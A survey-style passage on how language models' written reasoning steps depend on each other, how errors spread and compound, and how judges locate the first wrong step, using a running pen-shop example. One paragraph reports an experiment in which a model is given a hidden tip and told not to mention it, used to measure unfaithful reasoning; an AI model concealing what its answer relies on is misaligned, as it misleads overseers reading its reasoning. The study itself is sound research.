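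One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer declined over the next few sentences. The chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started converting the number to decimal. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Because this conflicted with its earlier 20, the model checked its arithmetic and found that it had counted a leading zero. A simpler test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, didn't show the importance of sentence 13 because the conversion hadn't yet produced a result.

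To find individual arrows, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence, so it couldn't use that sentence directly, and measured how its predictions changed for each later sentence. In the same trace, this linked the decision to recheck the 20 with the later discovery of the conflict. But the arrows correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some difference is expected because resampling also picks up indirect effects, but blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training. Causal graphs made this way are still rough estimates.

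They also take a lot of compute, because one hundred continuations per sentence come to about 14,000 for an average trace in this experiment. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* therefore predicts how important each sentence is from the model's internal activations, which takes much less compute.

Late steps may have especially little effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that a reasoning model's answer typically becomes fixed abruptly, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and omitting them shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. A text graph could still show an arrow from one of these steps to the answer, for instance if the model writes out a derivation of a number that was already fixed.

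### Comparing the text graph with the model's predictions

Liu and colleagues measure how much of a model's reliance on earlier steps the text graph accounts for. Their *semantic reasoning hypergraph* has one edge to each step Ai from its minimal premise set, σ(Ai), and one edge to the final answer Y from its minimal premise set, σ(Y). The hypergraph must be acyclic and have at least one path ending at the answer.

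A step can have more than one minimal premise set. If a trace states twice that the shop sold 72 pens, either statement is enough to derive the revenue. The extractor has to choose one, and the model may have used the other.

Liu and colleagues then compare five views of the same trace. The views differ in what each step can use besides the question. The final answer follows the same rule as the answer-reaching steps, the steps that have a path to the answer.

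| View | Answer-reaching steps | Off-path steps |
|---|---|---|
| F | all earlier steps | all earlier steps |
| F_Y | all earlier steps | their premises |
| H | their premises | their premises |
| H_Y | their premises | no earlier steps |
| B | no earlier steps | no earlier steps |

Take the revenue in the pen problem, whose only premise is the number sold. One KL divergence, D1, compares the model's predictions for the revenue step given all the earlier text with its predictions given only the question and the number sold. It measures reliance beyond the premises. Another, D2, compares the predictions given the question and the number sold with those given the question alone, and so measures reliance on the premises. Summed over all steps and the answer, they give

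unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2).

The share of reliance that goes into off-path steps, which they call inefficiency, uses the same total.

For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, unfaithfulness across the whole trace was 17.7% on MATH and 26.0% on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. For the final answer alone, it was 3.1% and 5.5%. The text graph therefore accounts for most of the reliance, especially for the final answer. These traces followed a prescribed format. When the model could write freely on MATH, unfaithfulness rose to 27.8% for the whole trace and 9.2% for the answer. Some of the reliance outside the graph may have little to do with reasoning, since a model also takes notation and phrasing from earlier steps.

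To check the measure of unfaithfulness, Liu and colleagues gave the model its own earlier answer, presented as a private tip from an expert, and told it not to mention the tip. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH. When the tip was an outline of the solution instead, unfaithfulness rose across the whole trace, though only slightly on mathematics. The tips were in the prompt rather than in an earlier step, so this tests the measure somewhat indirectly.

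Unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about it in every model and dataset. But unfaithfulness, like inefficiency, had no consistent relationship with correctness. A model can follow its written steps closely to a wrong answer, so a close match between the graphs isn't a sign that the reasoning is right.

### Predicting failure from structure

The shape of a graph helps predict whether the answer is correct. Banfi and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected steps, to predict whether a trace had led to a correct answer. The network received the position of each step, the number of arrows in and out, and the type and strength of each arrow, but none of the words. For traces by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 65.9%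 for a predictor that used only the length of the trace. For two other models, the graph network was right 65.4% and 64.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% and 61.4% for the length-only predictor.

These gains are modest, and the graph still carries some information from the text, because Llama read the steps to label the arrows with types such as inference or background knowledge. When Banfi and colleagues replaced all these types with a single one, accuracy for the first model fell to 66.1%, about the same as with length alone.

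The graph is also of little help in finding which step is wrong. A related network correctly classified about two thirds of relevant steps and of redundant steps, but fewer than 8% of steps with an internal error. This makes sense, because writing 92 instead of 96 in the pen problem doesn't change any of the graph's arrows.

The predictor gave more weight to early planning in correct traces and to steps that merge many threads in incorrect ones. Banfi and colleagues caution that these weights explain their predictor, not the language model. A hard question could cause both the merging and the wrong answer, in which case reducing the merging wouldn't help. To show that merging causes failures, researchers would have to make the model merge its results in smaller stages and see whether accuracy improves. The predictor can still be useful without a causal explanation. On another benchmark, using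 it to choose among five answers raised accuracy from 43.2% to 54.5%.

### What a correction has to reach

Fixing a step can change the answer only if the answer causally depends on that step. Jia and Mu altered steps in the model's reasoning, and their results suggest how often it does. On GSM8K, the model still reached the right answer in about 96% of cases, so restoring the original step would not have helped. On BBH, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 41% of cases, where a repair could help.

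An arrow in the text graph is a good reason to try a correction, but it doesn't guarantee that the correction will work. The direct test is to replace the step, have the model continue from there several times, and compare the answers with those it reaches from the uncorrected version.

Correcting a wrong step may not change the answer if the model has repeated the error elsewhere. Suppose the model wrongly writes that the shop sold 70 pens, repeats the number in a summary, and calculates the revenue from the summary. If someone corrects only the first statement, the profit may stay at 44 euros. The correction also has to be right. If the model changes 70 to 74 and recalculates, the profit moves from 44 to 52 euros, when it should be 48.

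## How one wrong step affects the rest

A wrong step can harm later steps in two ways. Steps that depend on it may use its wrong value, which spreads the error along the dependency graph. Its presence in the text may also make the model more likely to make new mistakes, even in steps that don't depend on it.

### Local errors, propagated errors and restored values

Dziri and colleagues compare the steps that a model wrote with the computation graph of a correct algorithm. They ask whether each step has the right value, and whether its operation really gives that value when applied to the numbers the model wrote for its parents. A step is *fully correct* if it and all its ancestors pass both checks. Otherwise, it may be one of the following:

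- A *local error* is a wrong inference from parents with correct values.
- A *propagated error* is a valid inference from at least one parent with a wrong value.
- A *restored value* is a correct value that comes from a wrong inference.

Suppose that in the pen problem, the model miscalculates three quarters of 96 as 62. The table shows two ways it might continue.

| Step | Correct value | The error spreads | The model restores the value |
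|---|---|---|---|
| n1, pens | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| n2, cost | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| n3, pens sold | 72 | 62 (local error) | 62 (local error) |
| n4, revenue | 144 | 124 (propagated error) | 144 (restored value) |
| n5, profit | 48 | 28 (propagated error) | 48 |

In the last column, the model writes "62 times 2 is 144". This is false, but 144 is the correct revenue, so the profit is correct too.

Some steps fit none of these categories. The profit in the last column is a valid inference from correct values, so it isn't an error of any type, but it isn't fully correct either because its ancestor n3 is wrong. If the model wrote "62 times 2 is 134", the revenue would have both a wrong parent and a wrong inference, which no category covers. Dziri and colleagues also count a step's value as wrong if the step doesn't appear in the reference graph, so a valid solution by another method would seem to contain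 errors.

### Errors at increasing depth

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested how well GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could multiply numbers of up to five digits, solve logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and pick numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking any two next to each other. When asked directly, ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications made it nearly perfect on the sizes in its training data, but it failed on larger ones, even when it was trained on written-out steps.

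Dziri and colleagues then sorted the steps by their layer in the graph, for GPT-4 with worked examples in the prompt and for the specially trained GPT-3. Almost all steps in the first layers were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in deeper layers. Propagated errors were usually more common than local ones. They concluded that the models could do single steps, perhaps from memory, but couldn't combine them into a correct whole.

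The pattern alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. A step is fully correct only if all its ancestors are, so the share of fully correct steps would fall with depth even if the model made slips at the same low rate at every depth. A single slip can also cause many propagated errors. If the model gets n1 wrong in the pen problem and does everything else correctly, it makes one local error and four propagated ones. The failure on larger problems is better evidence for their view, as is their finding that the training data contained the necessary partial computations more often for problems the models got right.

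Even correct answers often came with wrong steps. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from its training data, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the graph. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many products, but not the steps that lead to them.

Later models are much better at these tasks. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any reasoning, but five-digit ones are still too hard for frontier models to solve that way. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted a product as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5 scored 97.8% with maximal reasoning but only 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only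 42.2% even with maximal reasoning.

### The compounding argument

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun popularised an argument that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long outputs. Applied to steps, it has three premises:

1. Each step has the same probability e of being wrong.
2. Errors in different steps are independent.
3. Any wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

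If each step is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a model gets all n steps right with probability (1 − e)^n. If the answer is correct exactly when every step is, this is also the probability of a correct answer. With e = 0.02, that probability is 0.98^50, or about 36%, for 50 steps and below 2% for 200.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for chain length. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest chain it can complete with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, this is 34 steps at p = 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so although the formula predicts failure on long chains, it also predicts that small improvements in per-step accuracy let a model complete much longer ones.

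Dziri and colleagues proved two more general versions. The first is about width, where a model combines n independent partial results into one answer. Wrong partial results can still give the right answer by coincidence, as when errors in the cost and the revenue cancel out. If the probability of such a coincidence is below c_n, the probability of success is less than

c_n + (1 − e)^n × (1 − c_n).

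As n grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the coincidences. Long multiplication is an example because it adds one partial product for each digit of the multiplier.

The other version is about depth, where each step uses the result of the one before. Let s_n be the probability that the value is right after n steps, and let c be the highest probability that a step turns a wrong value into a right one. The value can be right after step n because it was already right and the model made no error, or because it was wrong and the model recovered. Therefore

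s_n ≤ (1 − e) × s_(n−1) + c × (1 − s_(n−1)) = (1 − e − c) × s_(n−1) + c.

Starting from s_1 = 1 − e and applying this repeatedly gives

s_n ≤ c/(c + e) + (1 − e − c)^(n−1) × (1 − e − c/(c + e)).

If c + e is below 1, the second term shrinks exponentially and the bound approaches c/(c + e). The probability of a wrong answer therefore rises towards a limit of at least 1 − c/(c + e). The paper's informal statement wrongly describes this probability as decreasing, but its formal proof doesn't repeat the error.

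A modest chance of recovery makes a big difference when e = 0.02:

| Chance of recovery per step (c) | Upper bound on success after 50 steps | Limit for very long chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 33% |
| 0.08 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 96% |

Dziri and colleagues expect c to be much smaller than e because they are thinking of lucky recoveries, where the model applies a step to a wrong number and happens to get the right result. But a model that notices its mistake and redoes the step could have a much higher c. The theorem would still hold, but it would no longer imply that long chains fail. Whether long chains fail depends on how c compares with e in real models. The same recursion applies to repeated revision, with rounds in place of steps.

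### Dependence between errors

Long addition provides some evidence that steps fail independently. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for only the sum. The models often carried a one when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. In problems with 15 of these borderline columns, the position of the first such mistake often roughly matched what one would expect if a model had the same independent chance of failing at each. However, several models were less likely to go wrong at the last borderline column.

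The models also sometimes shifted one number a few places relative to the other, which can make the entire sum wrong. Most of GPT-5's mistakes were shifts like this. It did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits. Such an error depends on the question as a whole, so it makes little sense to treat each digit as failing independently.

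*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) examines all mistakes together. Raju and Netrapalli ran two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1 on about 200,000 prompts from eight tasks, including multiplication and the list problem that Dziri and colleagues had used. The formula for independent errors fit the results poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, add up over a long text until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token.

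Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error could plausibly go. When q = 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × L²)),

where L is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent errors that gave the same 63% at length 100 would give about 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. So in this model, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply.

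The formula fit nearly all the results. The clear exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic until the prompt prescribed an algorithm. Accuracy on the list problem also fell with length as predicted, even though the prompt contained the full algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli therefore argue that accumulated noise explains the failures better than an inability to combine steps. This is plausible, but they measured only the accuracy of final answers, which other mechanisms might explain equally well. A version of the formula in which the inaccuracies are uncorrelated fit about as well.

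### Errors that don't reach the answer

The compounding argument includes every step, but only the answer's ancestors can pass a wrong value to it. If 20 of 50 steps are ancestors and e is 0.02, the probability that all the ancestors are right is 0.98^20, or 67%, compared with 36% for all 50 steps. The answer may still be right even if an ancestor is wrong. Jia and Mu's model ignored most of the altered steps on GSM8K, and the 82.3% figure from Dziri and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the premise that any wrong step makes the answer wrong.

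Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a similar objection about tokens. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and that the others rarely go wrong. With k key tokens out of n, the probability of a correct text is then roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n−k).

A text of 1,000 tokens might contain 50 key ones. If the model has an independent 2% chance of getting each key token wrong and never errs on the others, the probability that the text contains no errors is 36%. If all 1,000 tokens had that 2% chance of error, the probability would be about one in 600 million.

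This is a good reason not to apply the argument to every token. But if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, reliability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that reliability could level off in long texts, which would require the number of key tokens to stop growing. They hypothesise this without measuring it, and they call their model a synthesis of other findings. The hypothesis also seems unlikely to hold for long multiplication, where a longer problem has more steps that matter.

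### Using earlier steps that are still correct

A model can also stop an error from spreading by going back to correct information. In the pen problem, a model that has written 62 for the pens sold can still find the correct total of 96 in the text. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) studied how useful such information is by training a small model on step-by-step traces of algorithms that contained errors. For *static noise*, they changed digits after a program had produced the full trace, so later lines still followed from the true values. For *dynamic noise*, they changed a value while the program was running, so the error spread to later lines.

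The model learned addition perfectly even when static noise had changed 70% of the digits, and failed completely only at 90%. Dynamic noise did much more damage, even at lower levels. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model learns to draw on several earlier lines at once, so one wrong line matters little as long as the others are right. Their experiment tested errors in training data, so it's only indirect evidence about how a model handles mistakes in its own chain.

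Errors in a prompt can do more harm. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) inserted false statements into worked examples but kept the examples' final answers correct. GPT-3.5 solved 46.4% of base-9 addition problems after clean examples with eight statements each. Adding two false statements to each example reduced this to 23.2%, and adding six reduced it to 6.0%. Adding six true but irrelevant statements instead reduced it to 26.6%. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and it may have copied the false statements as part of the method.

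*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) comes closer to testing how a model responds to its own error. It altered single steps in chains that reasoning models had completed correctly, then had the same models continue. Robustness to these changes required extra computation, and a change of style alone could impair recovery.

### How past errors lead to new ones

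Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in the context make further errors more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This excludes errors carried over from earlier turns, so a lower score means the model made more new errors.

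Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*, and found that larger models are not less prone to it. With an error-free history, models with over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the number of turns alone didn't explain their loss of accuracy.

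Self-conditioning doesn't change the probability that a chain is free of errors, because the context contains no errors before the first one. After the first error, it adds new errors and probably reduces the chance of recovery. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple approximation in which the error rate at step t is e × (1 + a)^(t−1), where e is the error rate at the first step and a is the strength of the effect. If both are 0.02, the error rate rises from 2% to 5.3% by step 50. The formula is meant only to give an intuition, and nobody has fitted a to data.

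An error can even affect later results that don't logically depend on it. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a computation graph would have no arrows to it from the earlier digits of the answer. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit more accurately when the experimenters supplied the correct earlier digits.

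Reasoning may protect against self-conditioning. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. This estimate may overstate its reliability on strictly sequential problems, because a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups.

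Earlier mistakes seem harder to ignore when they concern the same question. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong solutions to a problem and told them to verify these solutions before solving it. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than without them. On 13 hard problems from AIME 2025, one wrong solution reduced the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8%, while GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 81.7%.

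Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four numbers. After seeing a wrong solution, the models wrote expressions that were closer to it in structure than their independent attempts were. Telling them it was wrong didn't remove the effect. When the models themselves correctly judged the solution to be wrong, some recovered fully, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than when it started fresh.

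*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes earlier in a conversation reduced performance by 10% to 62%, depending on the model. The models often repeated the mistake, even when the experimenters had picked it at random from the options of a multiple-choice question. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), showing a small model its own failed program reduced its success rate by 6.1 percentage points, while showing it correct programs for other tasks had no effect. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the harm. The failed program's relevance may matter as well as its errors, because it was the only program written for the same task. The effect largely disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters.

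In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that removing an error from the context can backfire for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Their agents looked up values and entered them in a grid, and the experimenters stopped them after a wrong entry. Another model then took over. It got 66% of the next few values right when a note named the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after a note without any information. When the experimenters rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%, because the grid still contained the wrong one. The truthful note also pointed out that the grid was still wrong, which may account for some of its benefit. In the pen problem, rewriting the history would be like changing the 62 pens to 72 but leaving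 the revenue at 124 euros.

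## Finding the step where the reasoning first went wrong

A model or another checker has to find a wrong step before the model can redo it, and the step where an error becomes obvious is often not the one that caused it. If the model writes 86 pens instead of 96 in the pen problem, the cost of 86 euros looks normal. The error becomes obvious when the model takes three quarters of 86 and gets 64.5, because a shop can't sell half a pen.

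The *source error* is the step where a mistake first enters the reasoning, here the count of pens (n1). The *exposure point* is the step where the mistake first becomes visible to a checker. Someone who reads only for plausibility first sees it at the number sold (n3), while someone who recalculates 12 × 8 sees it at n1. The exposure point therefore depends on the checker, unlike the source error.

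Repairing the reasoning at the exposure point can hide the original error. If the model rounds 64.5 pens down to 64, it gets a revenue of 128 euros and a profit of 42. Every number now looks plausible, but the profit is further from the correct 48 euros than the 43 it would have reached without rounding. Some errors never become visible. If the model wrongly counts 92 pens, it calculates that the shop sells 69 and makes a profit of 46 euros, and no step looks odd.

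A trace can also have more than one source error. If the model starts from a correct count but gets both the cost and the number sold wrong, neither mistake caused the other, and which one comes first depends only on the order in which the model wrote them. A checker that stops at the first error leaves the other uncorrected.

### First-error benchmarks

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to school, competition and Olympiad problems. A judge has to name the earliest wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and the judge should name that step. The benchmark covers only the first error because it is debatable whether a later step is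 correct when it follows validly from a wrong value.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, the share of flawed solutions in which the judge identifies the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A judge that accepts every solution scores zero because it never identifies a wrong step.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions, using reference solutions for help. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on its label, and they discarded about 30% for lack of agreement. Among the flawed solutions they kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the first three annotators had agreed only 48% of the time, so a judge that disagrees with a label there may sometimes be right.

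The annotators also found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with a correct final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A correct answer to a hard problem is therefore weak evidence that the steps are right.

A judge can also name the right step without understanding the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly blamed the second step of a solution about handshakes, but then gave the corrected answer as 22 instead of 12. The paper therefore uses a stricter version of ProcessBench, in which the critic must also supply a correction that leads to a valid solution. This is a better test for a judge that will be used for revision.

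### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. One way to locate an error is to take the first step whose score falls below a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5.

Human labels for the training data are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically. Math-Shepherd, for example, rates a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the correct answer. But this method labels a wrong step as good if the model usually restores the correct value later.

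On ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd's average F1 was 31.5. A similar-sized model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, scored 56.5. In the 2026 paper, a reward model with automatic labels again had a very low F1, and the best overall result came from a model with much more step-level supervision.

Among models with no special training for the task, those that could reason before giving a verdict did better. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o.

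### Reading the whole trace or one step at a time

The simplest method is to give a judge the complete trace and ask for the first error. The judge sees an error's later consequences, so it could notice the 64.5 pens and work back to the count of 86. But it has to check many steps at once and may skip some.

In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with number triangles. A triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each number in the next row is the sum of two neighbours, until only one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In about half of the triangles, a program changed one digit in one of the sums. When a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters read whole triangles, its F1 fell from 99.6 with two starting numbers to 49.5 with eight. The prompt had told it to check every equation, and its written review looked as if it had.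 When the same model received one addition at a time, it scored 98.1. Since a calculator could check these sums perfectly, the result is mainly useful as evidence that models lose track of details when they judge a whole trace at once.

A judge can instead check each step in turn, given the question and everything written before that step. The judge then can't skip a step, but the earlier text may mislead it. For example, a cost of 86 euros looks right if the trace already contains 86 pens.

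*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* measured how well models classify the steps in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. GPT-4o correctly classified 96% of the correct steps, but only 48% of the local errors and 13% of the propagated ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 97%, 61% and 12%.

### Checking a step from its premises

The same paper proposes a method, PARC, that gives the judge less to read. A model first lists the premises of each step. It then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and whether the step follows from its premises alone. Finally, a program traces the graph's arrows to mark the propagated errors.

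With this method, GPT-4o correctly classified 55% of local errors and 45% of propagated errors. Llama 3.1 70B reached 75% and 58%. Much of the improvement on propagated errors comes from automatic labeling. If the judge rejects the count of 86 pens, the program can label the cost, the number sold, the revenue and the profit as propagated errors, even if the model finds nothing else wrong.

Small models mistook more correct steps for errors when they didn't see the full context. On correct solutions to MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B rated 91% of the steps correctly when it saw all the earlier text, but only 51% when it saw just the premises. GPT-4o's figure fell from 99% to 92%. The reference labels came from OpenAI's o1-preview, and in a manual check of 71 samples, the researchers disagreed with five of its error labels.

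The paper also compared natural mistakes with mistakes that GPT-4o had inserted into correct GSM8K solutions. When GPT-4o judged each step from its premises, it classified 87% of the steps correctly in the solutions with inserted errors and 65% in those with natural ones. Benchmarks with artificial errors may therefore overstate how accurate judges are.

Premise-based checking can also miss contradictions between branches. Suppose a model writes that the shop sold 64 pens, and later calculates from the boxes that it sold 72. Neither statement is a premise of the other, so the two never appear together in the judge's input.

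### Checking in graph order

Graph of Verification (GoV) checks the steps one by one in topological order. A step counts as verified only if it passes and the judge has already verified all its parents. The process stops at the first failure and reports that step as the error.

The user chooses how large each unit is and how much context the judge receives. For the number triangles, Fang and colleagues made each unit a single addition and gave only the two numbers being added as context. For ProcessBench, they made each unit a whole paragraph and gave the judge every earlier paragraph it had accepted. The "graph" there is just the order of the text, so the ProcessBench results provide little evidence about whether knowing the real dependencies helps.

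The results are still good. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored an F1 of 49.4 when it read whole solutions, 66.5 with PARC and 72.7 with GoV. On the Olympiad problems, GoV raised the share of errors located from 22.4% to 55.0%, but lowered the share of correct solutions accepted from 90.0% to 79.9%. Llama 3.3 70B did not improve on GSM8K, scoring 78.6 both with whole solutions and with GoV.

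These findings seem to conflict with the PARC experiments, where judges did worse when given the full earlier text, probably because the tasks differ. PARC judges had to classify every step, including those after a mistake. In GoV, the prompt describes the earlier steps as correct and the process stops at the first rejection, so the judge should never have to classify a step that inherits an error.

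That only works if the judge catches the source error. If it accepts 86 pens, every later prompt presents that number as verified. The judge may then reject 64.5 pens and report n3, which is the exposure point. If the model has rounded to 64, the judge may report the rounding, which is a real mistake but not the first one.

### Using later steps as evidence

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, address this gap with a method they call Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO). A model makes two judgments about each step i:

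- *Incoming evidence*, I_i, is 1 if the question and the accepted earlier steps support the step, and 0 if they don't.
- *Outgoing evidence*, O_i, is 1 if the step is a valid basis for the next step in the text, and 0 if it isn't.

The *mismatch set* M contains every step with I_i = 1 and O_i = 0. Such a step looks fine given what came before it but doesn't fit what comes next. The fault could lie in the step itself, the next one, or a smaller inference inside either. In the refinement stage, PRO splits the two steps into smaller pieces and checks them again. If the conflict disappears, PRO stops flagging the mismatch. The detected exposure point is the earliest step that either fails the incoming check or still has a mismatch after refinement.

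PRO then looks for the source. A model reads the whole trace and proposes up to five candidates, and PRO makes sure the detected step is among them. The model rewrites each candidate and repeats the incoming and outgoing checks on the new version. It then chooses one candidate as the source, considering the order of the steps, the detected exposure point and the results of the rewrites.

One medical example is a reasoning trace about what damages the insulin-producing cells of a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. The second step commits to a cause without enough support. The third and fourth steps are plausible statements about genes and immune cells. The fifth refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is absurd because furosemide is a drug. GoV identified the fifth step as the first error, while PRO correctly identified the second.

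Wang and colleagues also prove that incoming evidence can't always reveal a problem. A checker that uses only this evidence stops at the first step with I_i = 0, while one that uses both kinds of evidence stops at the first step that either has I_i = 0 or belongs to M. The second checker therefore never stops later than the first, and it stops earlier if a mismatch precedes the first rejection.

Their other proof compares two traces in which every step passes the incoming check. In one trace, the first step doesn't fit the second, while in the other, all steps fit. A rule that uses only incoming evidence receives the same row of ones for both traces, so it must give them the same verdict and be wrong about one.

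The proofs are correct but follow almost directly from the definitions, and they concern the exposure point, not the source. They don't show that a perfect judge would need to read ahead, since the statement that 12 × 8 is 86 is false whatever comes later. Later steps help when a real judge misses such a mistake, or when the earlier text doesn't settle whether a claim is true.

The outgoing check also follows the order of the text rather than the dependency graph. If the model writes the cost directly after the count of 86 pens, the count passes, because 86 pens at 1 euro cost 86 euros. If it writes the number sold first, the half pen can immediately reveal that the count is wrong. The number sold doesn't depend on the cost, so a strict judge could report a mismatch between the two even when both are correct.

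The rewriting test has a similar weakness. When PRO changes the 86 pens to 96, it leaves the next step unchanged, so that step's cost of 86 euros no longer fits. The step where the error began can therefore fail the test because later steps inherited its error. The model that makes the final choice is given the full trace and can overrule the test, but a fairer test would first recompute the steps that depend on the changed one.

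### What the later evidence adds

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with three other methods on the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. They also built a medical benchmark from the MedReason dataset, with 225 original traces and 225 copies with an inserted error. Each table cell gives the F1 calculated from their reported accuracies, first for GSM8K and then for MedReason.

| Judge | Whole trace | PARC | GoV | PRO |
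|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.6 / 30.1 | 68.6 / 39.3 | 79.3 / 41.2 | 79.1 / 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.1 / 41.1 | 71.7 / 48.9 | 82.1 / 42.5 | 83.2 / 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 / 38.3 | 80.3 / 35.1 | 86.8 / 43.0 | 87.4 / 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4 / 20.6 | 74.3 / 29.7 | 79.1 / 21.8 | 80.1 / 41.3 |

On GSM8K, PRO was at most about one point better than GoV, and it was slightly worse with the smallest model. With Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located 12 more of the 207 errors than GoV but wrongly rejected 13 more of the 193 correct solutions. The gains on MedReason were larger, between 2 and 20 points, but PRO raised more false alarms than GoV with all four judges. With PRO, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted only 49% of the correct medical traces.

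PRO also did better on large number triangles. With Llama 3.3 as the judge and eight starting numbers, it scored 56.5, compared with 46.6 for GoV. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater distance between where an error occurs and where it is exposed. But a judge can check each sum using only the two numbers being added, so an ideal judge would find every error at its source. The gain may instead come from giving an unreliable judge a second chance to catch errors.

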